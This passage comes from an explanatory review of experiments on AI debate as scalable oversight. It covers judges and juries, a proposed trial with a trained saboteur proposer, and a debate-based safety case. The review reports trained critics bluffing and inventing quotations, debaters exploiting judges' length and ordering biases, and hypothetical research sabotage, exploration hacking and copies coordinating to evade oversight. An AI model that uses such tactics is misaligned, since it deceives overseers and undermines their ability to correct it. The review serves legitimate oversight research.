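Kenton and colleagues' judge solved 66.7% of the unseen problems on its own. The model they were training started slightly below that. Even after debate training, it was only eight points ahead of the judge, and the model trained on the correct answers was less than eleven points ahead.

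For most problems, then, the judge could have checked the proposer's answer by solving the problem itself, so a critic may help just by making the judge do that work. In the debate runs, the judge reasoned through the solutions step by step, whereas without a critic it came to accept unjustified claims. Keeping a competent judge attentive is valuable, since lazy grading can ruin a training run. The headline result is good evidence that a critic can do this, but weak evidence that a critic can help a judge supervise a model whose work the judge couldn't have done.

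The remaining third of the problems matter more for that second claim. The debate-trained model must have solved some of them, because it scored higher than the judge. A natural next step is to report the judge's errors separately for the problems it could and couldn't solve alone. If a critic reduced false acceptances equally in both groups, the case for debate would be much stronger.

Kenton and colleagues came closer to this by weakening the judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem alone. Training without a critic then went wrong sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped further, although the reply had made no difference with the normal judge. Training with all three speeches under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with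 two speeches under the normal judge. The study's most encouraging result is that debate seems to have helped more when the judge could do less alone.

The speeches were less encouraging. In two-speech debates, the critic mostly bluffed, including by inventing quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the weakened judge. In three-speech debates, the proposer responded with emphatic and accusatory language, though the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

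The judge's task was also harder than it needed to be, because the judge had to rule on the final answer and not on the reasoning. A judge who accepts that the critic has found a real flaw may still have to work out the answer alone. In the debates Irving and colleagues imagined, by contrast, refuting one step is enough to win.

### What critics learn

In early runs without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe whichever side wrote more. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the same team's plain-language account. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. A 150-word limit fixed the problem here, but critics can't always explain a subtle error in that space.

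They are not troubled by dishonest critics as such, because a developer keeps only the proposer's first answer after training, and the critic matters only for its effect on that answer. They compare an ideal critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Their actual critics fell short of this, pointing out some real gaps in the solutions but also quibbling over the wording of problems and demanding a verdict in capital letters.

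The attorney comparison assumes a judge who can tell a good objection from a bad one. If the judge can't, false objections will reduce the reward for correct solutions as much as true objections reduce it for wrong ones, and the critic will add only noise. The runs by Wells and colleagues show how much of this ability a judge can lose while the proposer still improves. It would be risky to assume that the improvement would continue indefinitely or carry over to tasks where right and wrong answers look more alike.

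Kenton and colleagues also tested whether critics could learn to be useful when trained with the correct answers. One critic was rewarded for classifying solutions correctly and learned to do this reasonably well, which shows that the model could tell good solutions from bad ones. Another was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. This second critic apparently struggled to convince the judge, whose verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change for the critic to learn from them. If so, improving the judge might help debate more than improving the critic.

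They also found that persuading the judge is easier to learn than mathematics, and that skill at persuasion carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics. They attribute this to the judge making the same kinds of mistake on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. Best-of-N selection therefore has a serious weakness as a substitute for training, because selecting within one question can't develop a habit that helps on all of them.

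It may also explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic was as good as an optimised one. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer was no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. A proposer that trains for thousands of debates has time to discover what a fixed critic overlooks. Picking the best of ten or twenty solutions leaves little chance of finding such gaps. Both findings are tentative, but the result from training should count for more to anyone who intends to train with debate.

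### Whether a critic who may agree is debating

A reader objected to Elasky and colleagues that a critic who is free to agree with the proposer is more like a grading assistant than an opponent, so such experiments reveal little about dishonest models. They replied that they wanted a fair comparison with open consultancy, and that an assigned 50/50 split would not resemble ordinary use. They also proposed training such debaters with a reward that makes one gain and the other lose when they disagree. When they agree, neither gains, and both lose if they are wrong.

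These rules would bring back the risk of collusion, which Irving and colleagues tried to avoid by making debate zero-sum. On a real task, only the judge can say that both debaters are wrong, so the debaters lose nothing if they agree on a falsehood and the judge believes it.

Debaters can be free to choose their positions and still not cooperate. In Kenton and colleagues' game, the proposer could give any answer, but the critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected that answer. Some critics had instructions to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, while others had instructions to make the strongest case against every solution. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when both sets of instructions produced the same behaviour. Whether a trained critic is adversarial therefore seems to depend on its reward, with the prompt mattering only at the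 start. Preliminary versions of the game that allowed a draw did no better than training without a critic.

Letting the proposer choose its answer is also necessary if the aim is to improve its answers, because a model that always argues for an assigned answer has none of its own to improve. The objection applies better to critics who gain nothing by disagreeing, and to experiments whose debaters have no wish to deceive. Kenton and colleagues' game gives the critic a reason to disagree, but its debaters have no wish to deceive. When they told the proposer to give wrong answers, training soon taught it to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call this a mild test, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might not give up deception so readily. They also warn that two copies of a model that is already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

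## Human judges, model judges and their errors

In the training runs described above, the judge was always a language model. Irving and colleagues planned to use a model trained to predict human verdicts, but most experiments use an ordinary weaker model. Such a model can safely stand in for people only if debate improves its verdicts about as much as it improves theirs, and if it has no weaknesses of its own for debaters to exploit. Some critics have already learned to sway model judges by bluffing.

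### The same debates before people and models

Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges in their 2026 study. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, taking three turns each of at most 100 words. In five experiments, 507 participants each gave one judgment. The study also collected more than 75,000 judgments from models.

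Before the debate, participants chose between two general views of the technology and then between the two statements. Some believed, for example, that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or funded research into them and then gave up. The second statement fits the mistaken belief, but it is false. In the debate, one side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, while the other argued that a country can't ban something that doesn't exist.

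| Experiment | People | Correct before | Correct after | Switched to the truth | Switched away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Assigned consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 |

The 16-point gain after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but these judges had done worse than guessing before they read anything. Their final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, since coin tosses would land at least that far from half about one time in six. The final scores after debate and consultancy differ by only nine points, which could also be chance. The changes of mind are stronger evidence. Of the 23 judges who switched after a debate, 19 moved to the true statement, compared with 16 of the 34 who switched after consultancy.

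Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

In the third experiment, people read a debate on one question and then answered another about the same technology. After the debate about the flight ban, for instance, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues concluded that corrections carry over, because people ended up about as accurate as in the main experiment, but the evidence for this is weak. The gain was not significant, and the interval for the difference between the two experiments runs from −15 to +13 points. Any carry-over may also have been easy here, since someone who learns from the debate that Concorde carried passengers can use that fact to answer the question about the accident.

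Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. The five larger models already chose the true statement 85% to 93% of the time before any debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance (p = 0.068), and the accuracy of the other three did not change significantly. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The order of the speeches strongly affected some small models' accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second.

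To leave more room for improvement, the researchers then told the models to hold either the true or the false general view. Debate now raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but did not significantly change the accuracy of the other three. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever view it had been told to hold.

The study's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is stronger than this evidence supports. A model instructed to be a sceptic may keep answering in character even if it follows the argument, as the researchers acknowledge. Without such instructions, the five larger models had less room to improve than people did and ended up far more accurate, at 79% to 96%. That accuracy is weak evidence of how well a model would judge questions whose answers it has never seen.

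Earlier comparisons disagree too. Khan and colleagues found people more accurate than model judges in every format they tried, while Rahman and colleagues found GPT-4o about as accurate as people. Models differ too much for "a weaker model" to count as one kind of judge. Two judges who are each right 75% of the time may have different weaknesses, so an experimenter who wants to use a particular model in place of people should give both the same debates and check whether they get the same ones wrong.

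### Debates in which one side uses tricks

Human judges also have weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested some of them with four detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story, and said who was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use logical fallacies, jargon, extra length or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick to whatever they hear first. The rhetorical device sometimes helped the side accusing the culprit and sometimes the other side.

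The side that spoke first won 67% of verdicts when its own speeches contained the device and 50% when its opponent's did. Half of that gap is the average shift towards the side with the device, which the researchers estimated at 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, and none was statistically significant on its own. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not have been purely rhetorical.

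Before people judged these debates, the researchers tested each manipulated one on six language models. They kept it only if the device moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away, and they rewrote the rest until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure the effect of ordinary jargon or padding. They may be closer to the effect of tactics a debater would discover by training against a model judge. If so, it is worrying that text chosen for its effect on models also worked on people. But no human judges saw the rejected versions, so the study can't show how much the selection contributed to the effect.

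A more serious limitation is that Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttal addressed the original argument and never answered the trick. Debate is supposed to protect the judge by letting the opponent say that a piece of jargon is empty or that an inference doesn't follow. The study shows that rhetoric can persuade people when nobody objects to it, but leaves open whether it would still do so after a good objection.

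Weak evidence suggests that an objection would help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, they identified it after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Halving that gap, as for the devices, gives a shift of 11 points, about the same as for extra length. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the gap may come from two of the stories being harder than the other two.

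### Persuasion with and without an opponent

Far larger experiments have measured how well AI persuades people when it has no opponent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, a person rated a policy, talked about it for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The strongest human group was 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than that. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

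AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The human debaters wrote about 54 words per reply in roughly a minute and a half, while the AI systems wrote 294 almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

A judge who heard only one such system could easily be misled, which is a good reason to doubt consultancy. But the result doesn't show what happens when two equally persuasive systems oppose each other. Their efforts might cancel out, leaving the judge to decide on the evidence, or both might make more claims than anyone has time to check. The policy questions also had no correct answers, so a change of opinion wasn't necessarily a mistake. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when both debaters became more persuasive, but their judges could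 rely on verified quotations. The finding about length suggests that strict word limits matter, both to keep the sides equal and to make the debate short enough to check.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The harm done by judges' mistakes depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. Random error varies between judges and from day to day, so it tends to cancel when several judges vote. Systematic error goes the same way every time, so adding judges doesn't remove it. If most people trust the longer argument, for example, a debater can win by writing more, even with a large panel of judges.

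A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose that each member of a jury is right with probability *p* and that their errors are independent. A majority of three is right when all three jurors are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three jurors err independently and each is right with probability *p* = 0.7, their majority is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4%. Suppose instead that the jurors share a blind spot. Each is right 80% of the time on five questions out of six, but only 20% of the time on the sixth, so a single juror is still right 70% of the time overall. Suppose also that a debater learns to steer every dispute toward the kind of question the jurors usually get wrong.

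| Jurors | Independent errors | Shared blind spot | Debater always reaches the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.4% | 10.4% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 82.0% | 2.0% |

If jurors share a blind spot that covers one question in six, a jury of any size can answer at most 83.3% of questions correctly, because a large jury gets the questions in the blind spot wrong almost every time. If a debater always steers the debate into the blind spot, a jury does much worse than a single juror.

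In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposed that juries of people should oversee debates. Voudouris argued that juries would help if the jurors' errors were relatively unrelated, but could amplify a bias the jurors shared.

Current models share a great many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows or contradicts it. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth. If *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the average correlation between their errors:

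effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) also reports that the best jury of three small models beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points.

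People's errors seem less alike. By the same measure, human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across three sets of questions. But the correct answer in Kohli's test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. A mistake that most people make would therefore count as correct, even though a debater could exploit it.

### Designing debates around human error

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving (2025) asked how the rules of debate could account for systematic error. When a person is consistently wrong about a question, the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

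They assume that people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues for a claim, and the other, Bob, argues against it. Bob may change the human's answers to at most a share ε of all questions. With perfect players, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives whichever answers Bob changes.

The error rate on "all questions" depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer nearly every debate to questions in that 1%. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore does little to guarantee that people will judge debates accurately. Experimenters can at least read the debates to see which questions trained debaters end up asking, and test people on those.

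A reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could provide better answers to compare against. Developers could also raise ε until debate stopped producing useful results, then lower it a little. The same reader worried that the answers relevant to a narrow question are a tiny share of all answers, so Bob might be able to overwrite all of them and Alice could lose even when her claim was true.

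### Voting and discussion among judges

Carro and colleagues tested juries with both people and models. They grouped people from three of the experiments into 72 juries of three who had read the same debate, and counted the votes they had cast before any discussion. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident jurors raised the latter figure to 65.3%, the highest for human judges in the study. Most of the improvement came from the debate. Individual judges in much the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after reading, so a simple majority vote added only about one percentage point.

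In one of those experiments, people then discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, though not statistically significantly. After the discussion it was 62.2%, but their confidence had risen. People who discussed the debate with two language models improved slightly, but this could also be due to chance.

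Discussion sometimes made model judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three copies without that requirement, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the idea that juries need members who make different mistakes. But the judges in the mixed panels also had instructions to play people of different backgrounds, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement.

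The debaters in these studies argued for statements that the researchers had assigned, and none of them was trying to exploit the jury. The results therefore describe the jurors' average errors, whereas a trained debater would look for their worst errors.

### What to record about the judges

An experimenter should record what judges believe before the debate and how much they trust the model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more messages with the model were right less often. Participants may have relied on their own knowledge when they had it and believed the model when they didn't. This strategy raises scores but catches none of the model's mistakes on questions the person can't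 answer. In their own experiment with 192 people, the model alone was right 75% of the time, people who could question it 69%, and people who also read an argument for each answer 73%. A test of debate should therefore report how well judges would have done by always accepting the model's answer.

Confidence is useful when it tracks accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that human judges in the debate and discussion experiments were right in 75.0% of the verdicts they gave with at least 85% confidence, though only 27.6% of all verdicts were that confident. A developer could train on those verdicts and discard the rest. But when Recchia and colleagues had freelancers check a model's answers online, the freelancers became more confident even in answers that were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4, when instructed to hold a false view, was less confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

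A hurried judge may rely on surface features such as length. Liu and colleagues set a minimum viewing time for each speech and excluded people who read faster than 400 words per minute. They and Carro and colleagues also removed inattentive participants, which is reasonable, but a developer who hires raters will get some inattentive ones. *Cognitive Science*, a UK AISI research agenda that Irving posted in 2025, raises the question of whether more time for reflection would help or hurt, given that slower judges produce less training data. An experimenter could answer this by varying the time limit and reporting accuracy both per verdict and per hour of work.

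Judges in every group should have the same incentives. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate judges earned an average of £16.93 an hour, while consultancy judges earned £11.48. The researchers had adjusted the pay during the study. The difference may not have affected the verdicts, but it is an avoidable reason to doubt the comparison. Liu and colleagues paid everyone $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. The bonus encourages careful judging, but a developer can't offer one on questions whose answers nobody knows, so some judges in a test should work for a flat fee.

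## An experiment that would count

No published study of debate seems to have combined hard questions, trained debaters, checked sources, strong baselines and human judges. A research group that wanted to combine them in one experiment would have to make its choices, including the arbitrary ones, before seeing any results.

### Questions the judges cannot answer

The group could ask specialists to write 520 new questions, so that no model could have been trained on them. Half would be about clinical trials and half about chemistry, and each would have two possible answers and a folder of source documents. One question might be whether a trial's data support the claim that a drug prevents strokes. The answer would be no, because the analysis left out the patients who stopped taking the drug, who were sicker than the rest. Two more specialists would answer each question independently, and the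 group would drop any question on which the three specialists disagreed.

The judges would be educated adults with no background in either field. With every document and two hours per question, they should still be right only about half the time. The group would use a pilot to find suitable kinds of question, then measure unaided accuracy again with new people, since questions that some people get wrong tend to be a little easier for the next set.

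The judges should still be able to follow a critic who explains a single step, such as why the missing patients matter in the stroke trial.

### Seven conditions

| Condition | What the judge reads | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question and every source document | 2 hours |
| Open consultancy | One model's case for the answer it chose | 30 minutes |
| Single critique | A proposer's case and one attack on it | 30 minutes |
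| Debate | A proposer's case, an attack, and two more speeches from each side | 30 minutes |

The group would run each of the three assisted conditions twice, once checking only that quotations exist in the source and once also showing the surrounding paragraph, making seven conditions in all. The debaters would know which check applied and would be free to invent quotations.

Judges working alone get four times as long as the other judges and can read everything, so debate can't do better just by saving judges time. The models in the other two assisted conditions get extra thinking time, so that they use as much computation as the debaters.

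The group would assign judges to conditions at random and ask each judge for an answer and a confidence level before they see any arguments. Carro and colleagues found that judges who started out less confident gained more from debate, so a condition with unusually hesitant judges could look better than it is. Half the judges could skip giving an initial answer, to test whether giving one makes people stick to their first opinion.

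### Debaters who have practised

Each assisted condition needs its own trained models, because a consultant that has never practised persuasion is too easy to beat. The group would train them on separate questions, using a judge model that predicts human verdicts. A proposer is rewarded when the judge accepts its answer, and a critic when the judge rejects it. Kenton and colleagues noted in their 2024 comparison that debate theory predicts accurate supervision only once the debaters' training has converged, so training should continue until both sides stop improving.

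A proposer trained this way might choose the right answer on most questions, leaving few wrong ones to catch. The group would therefore train a second proposer, a saboteur, and reward it only when the judge accepts a wrong answer. Each proposer would argue half the questions, and the judges would not know which one they were reading. The critics would also practice arguing for falsehoods, because they would have to attack the ordinary proposer's correct answers.

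The main score would average the rate at which judges accept right answers and the rate at which they reject wrong ones. Judges would score 50% if they believed every proposer, however often the proposers were right. The group would also report the two rates separately, along with the results for each proposer.

Model judges could cover all seven conditions cheaply. People would judge the four that matter most: the judge alone, and the three assisted conditions with surrounding paragraphs shown. If every human judge used all the available time, the human judging would take 1,820 hours and cost about £36,000 at £20 an hour.

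### How many verdicts

Suppose judges score 60% after a single critique, and the group wants to know whether debate raises this to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula gives the number of verdicts in each condition, where 0.65 is the average of the two accuracies:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

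The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Smaller effects take many more verdicts to detect. A rise from 60% to 65% would take 1,471 per condition, about four times as many.

The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent, but a gullible judge tends to be gullible on every question. The correction for this is the same one that reduced Kohli's nine judges to about two effective votes. With ten verdicts per judge and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, from 356 to 516. The group therefore starts with 520 questions and uses each one once per condition. Asking several people to judge the same debate would cause a similar problem, because an unusually good or bad debate would affect all their verdicts.

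### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Before the experiment starts, the group would publish its analysis plan, including which judges it will exclude and when it will stop collecting data. It would also name one comparison as decisive. The best choice is probably to compare debate with a single critique, using human judges who see the surrounding paragraphs. A single critique already gives judges a second opinion, so debate adds only the continued argument.

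With the equivalent of 356 independent verdicts per condition, the difference between two accuracies has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If a gain of ten points is the smallest that would justify the extra cost of debate, the rules could be:

- Success: debate leads by more than seven points, so the margin of error excludes zero.
- Failure: debate leads by less than three points or trails, so the margin of error excludes a ten-point gain.
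- Inconclusive: debate leads by three to seven points.

The experiment succeeds about 80% of the time if debate's real advantage is ten points, and fails nearly 80% of the time if debate has no real advantage. This makes it a better test than an experiment that can only succeed or be inconclusive.

To count as a success, debate should also beat both open consultancy and the judge working alone, and judges should accept no more of the saboteur's answers after a debate than after a single critique. Without the last condition, debate could pass by making judges more willing to accept correct answers, even if it did nothing to stop the saboteur.

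The result could also depend on the kind of judge and what the judge can see. If debate passed with model judges but failed with people, the group would have evidence against using those models in place of people. If it passed only when judges could see the paragraphs around each quotation, a developer would know that checking that quotations are real is not enough.

### Three hundred debates without a mistake

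A ten-point gain would show that debate helps, but a judge who is right 70% of the time is still wrong in three cases out of ten. A developer who wants to rely on a system's answers needs a limit on how often they are wrong. Suppose the developer tests 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of such a clean run would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

With no errors in 300 trials, the developer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. A single error in 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%, and the developer would need 473 trials in total, with no further errors, to get back below 1%.

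The calculation assumes that the method will face the same mix of cases in use as in the test. This assumption fails if an adversary chooses the cases. Suppose a method fails on one question in 200. A test of 300 random questions would show no failures about 22% of the time. But a model that learned to steer towards the questions where the method fails, like the debater in the jury example, could be wrong whenever the answer mattered.

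More random trials would lower the limit on the average but would not solve this problem. The experimenter could instead give the saboteur thousands of questions and let it pick the 300 on which it expects to fool the judge. If it failed on all 300, the 1% limit would apply to questions this saboteur picks. A cleverer saboteur might still pick better questions, and a model that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over.

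### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for a somewhat superhuman AI system doing research inside an AI company. They were mainly worried that the system might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

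In their scenario, the system works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends back a document like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The argument that this is safe depends on four claims:

1. Debate training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
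3. That share stays small while the system is in use.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The training runs in the group's experiment would bear on the first claim. A system's scores may stop rising because it has found the best strategy, or because it is exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding a strategy to keep training from reinforcing it. For example, a debater might withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it.

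Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and training the other further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. They don't yet know how to reliably rule out exploration hacking, and call this a major gap.

Experiments with human judges matter most for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, so they care about systematic ones. They propose trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where experimenters can compare people's verdicts with the right answers. They add that good results might not be enough, because judges who do well in mathematics may do badly where nobody can check the answers, judges may have biases that nobody has thought to look for, and nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough. The group's 520 questions would help with the first doubt by adding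 fields outside mathematics, but specialists can still settle every one of those questions.

The company supports the third claim by retraining the system at regular intervals while using it. Any answer or action can be the subject of a debate. If the system starts to behave differently after the test, training should correct it. But the correction comes after the first mistakes, so the argument works only in what Buhl and colleagues call low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes can do little damage.

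For the fourth claim, they assume that every remaining error is as harmful as a highly capable adversary could make it. The company then has to estimate how many bad actions effective sabotage would take. Suppose the system takes 2,000 actions in a run and an average of 1%, or 20, are bad. That error rate leaves a comfortable margin if sabotage takes 200 well-placed actions, but it is far too high if a single altered result is enough. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors from adding up across runs, although the copies might still find ways to coordinate.

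As an extra check, the company holds several debates about the finished paper and uses it only if it passes every one. If each debate wrongly passed a false paper 30% of the time and the errors were independent, five debates would let through only 0.24% of false papers. But if all five judges had the same weakness, a paper written to exploit it could pass every time. The check would also reject some sound papers. With independent errors, a sound paper that passes each debate 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time.

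The third and fourth claims both fail where a single action could be disastrous, as Buhl and colleagues expect will be the case for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that early systems, kept under careful conditions, could do alignment research that makes later ones safer. They also suggest debating possible actions before the system takes any of them, which might extend the argument to riskier settings. They do not think anyone can make a strong safety case of this kind with current methods. They want experiments to test, among other things, whether training reliably leads to good play and whether obfuscated arguments appear as the theory predicts.

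### Oversight against the gap in skill

A safety case for a future system would rest partly on experiments with weaker ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. In the debate game, two debaters argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge won by choosing the right answer.

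They gave each model two Elo ratings for each game, one for each role. Elo is the rating system used in chess. If the overseer has rating *G* and the model it oversees has rating *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400))

Equal Elo ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated side about a 91% chance. The researchers measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, to see how much a model's skill at each role improved with its general ability.

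On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger models were better judges, but stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Results were similar for the QuALITY stories and a set of logic questions. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the judge's strength made little difference either. Engels and colleagues found the pattern promising because it suggests that a model specialised in judging could remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

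They also estimated what would happen under nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so if the steps were independent, the chance of overall success would be the product of the chances at each step. Five steps that each succeed 95% of the time would all succeed only 77% of the time. In practice, a failure at one step would put an untrustworthy model in charge of the next.

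With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden traitor), 10.0% for detecting backdoors in code and 9.4% for a role-played attempt by an AI to escape its developer. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate of the four. This is correct, but it makes debate look better than it was. Its success rate was only 1.7 percentage points above the 50% that a judge would get by tossing a coin, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

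The 51.7% is also an extrapolation. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. Each set had only 20 questions, and the debaters followed prompts without training in debate. The figure is therefore weak evidence that debate would fail at a 400-point gap, and the flat line for debaters is also weak evidence that persuasion will stay harmless.

The flat line could have two causes. Engels and colleagues expected it because debate is adversarial, and greater skill helps both sides. But their own model of how skill grows allows another explanation. In that model, performance on a task stays flat until ability passes some threshold, then rises, and eventually levels off.

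All three stages appeared in a simple counting game, where models wrote programs to play and the strongest models found the perfect strategy. Someone who had tested only the weakest models would have concluded that ability didn't matter. The debaters may likewise have been too weak to mislead a judge on purpose. Only a test with stronger debaters, trained to win, could show which explanation is right.

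### Repeating the test at wider gaps

The research group could repeat its experiment with four sets of debaters of increasing ability, keeping the training method, the questions and the pool of judges the same. It should widen the ability gap between debaters and judges by strengthening the debaters, because gaps of the same size can produce different success rates. Engels and colleagues found that a weaker judge lowered the success rate, while a stronger debater barely changed it.

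A second series could vary the judges' ability, since Jiang and colleagues found that debate did worse than a cooperative method with weak judges and better with stronger ones. The judges would need to differ in ability on these particular questions. Jiang and colleagues had to leave one pair of experts out of their analysis because the judges' abilities hardly varied for that pair.

Suppose judges score around 70% at each of four equally spaced gaps, with the equivalent of 356 independent verdicts at each. If the true relationship is a straight line, the group can estimate accuracy one step beyond the widest gap to within about six points. The margin grows to about 12 points at four steps beyond, so an estimate of 70% would have a range of 58% to 82%. These margins don't account for the possibility that the relationship is curved.

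The group could test its ability to extrapolate by holding back the strongest debaters. It would fit a line to the results from the first three sets of debaters, publish a prediction for the fourth and only then run the fourth. Suppose the first three results were 76%, 74% and 72%, and the line predicted 70%. If the fourth result were 55%, the group would learn that accuracy can drop without warning, which is more useful than a line fitted to all four results afterwards. A correct prediction would justify some trust in extrapolating one step further, but much less in extrapolating ten steps.

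Specialists still have to know the answers, so the experiment cannot test debate far beyond human expertise. Debates about questions that nobody can answer yet but that will be settled later, such as the outcome of a clinical trial that is still running, could go a little further, although the debaters might not know the answers either.

### Whether a trend can support trust

Extrapolating is easier to justify for debate than for most methods, because the theory explains why a trend might continue. As debaters become more capable, the liar gets better at lying, but its opponent also gets better at finding lies. The gap between the debaters stays the same while the gap between them and the judge grows. If the judge's accuracy held steady across several wide gaps between judge and debaters, and critics kept finding the real errors, the theory and the evidence would support each other.

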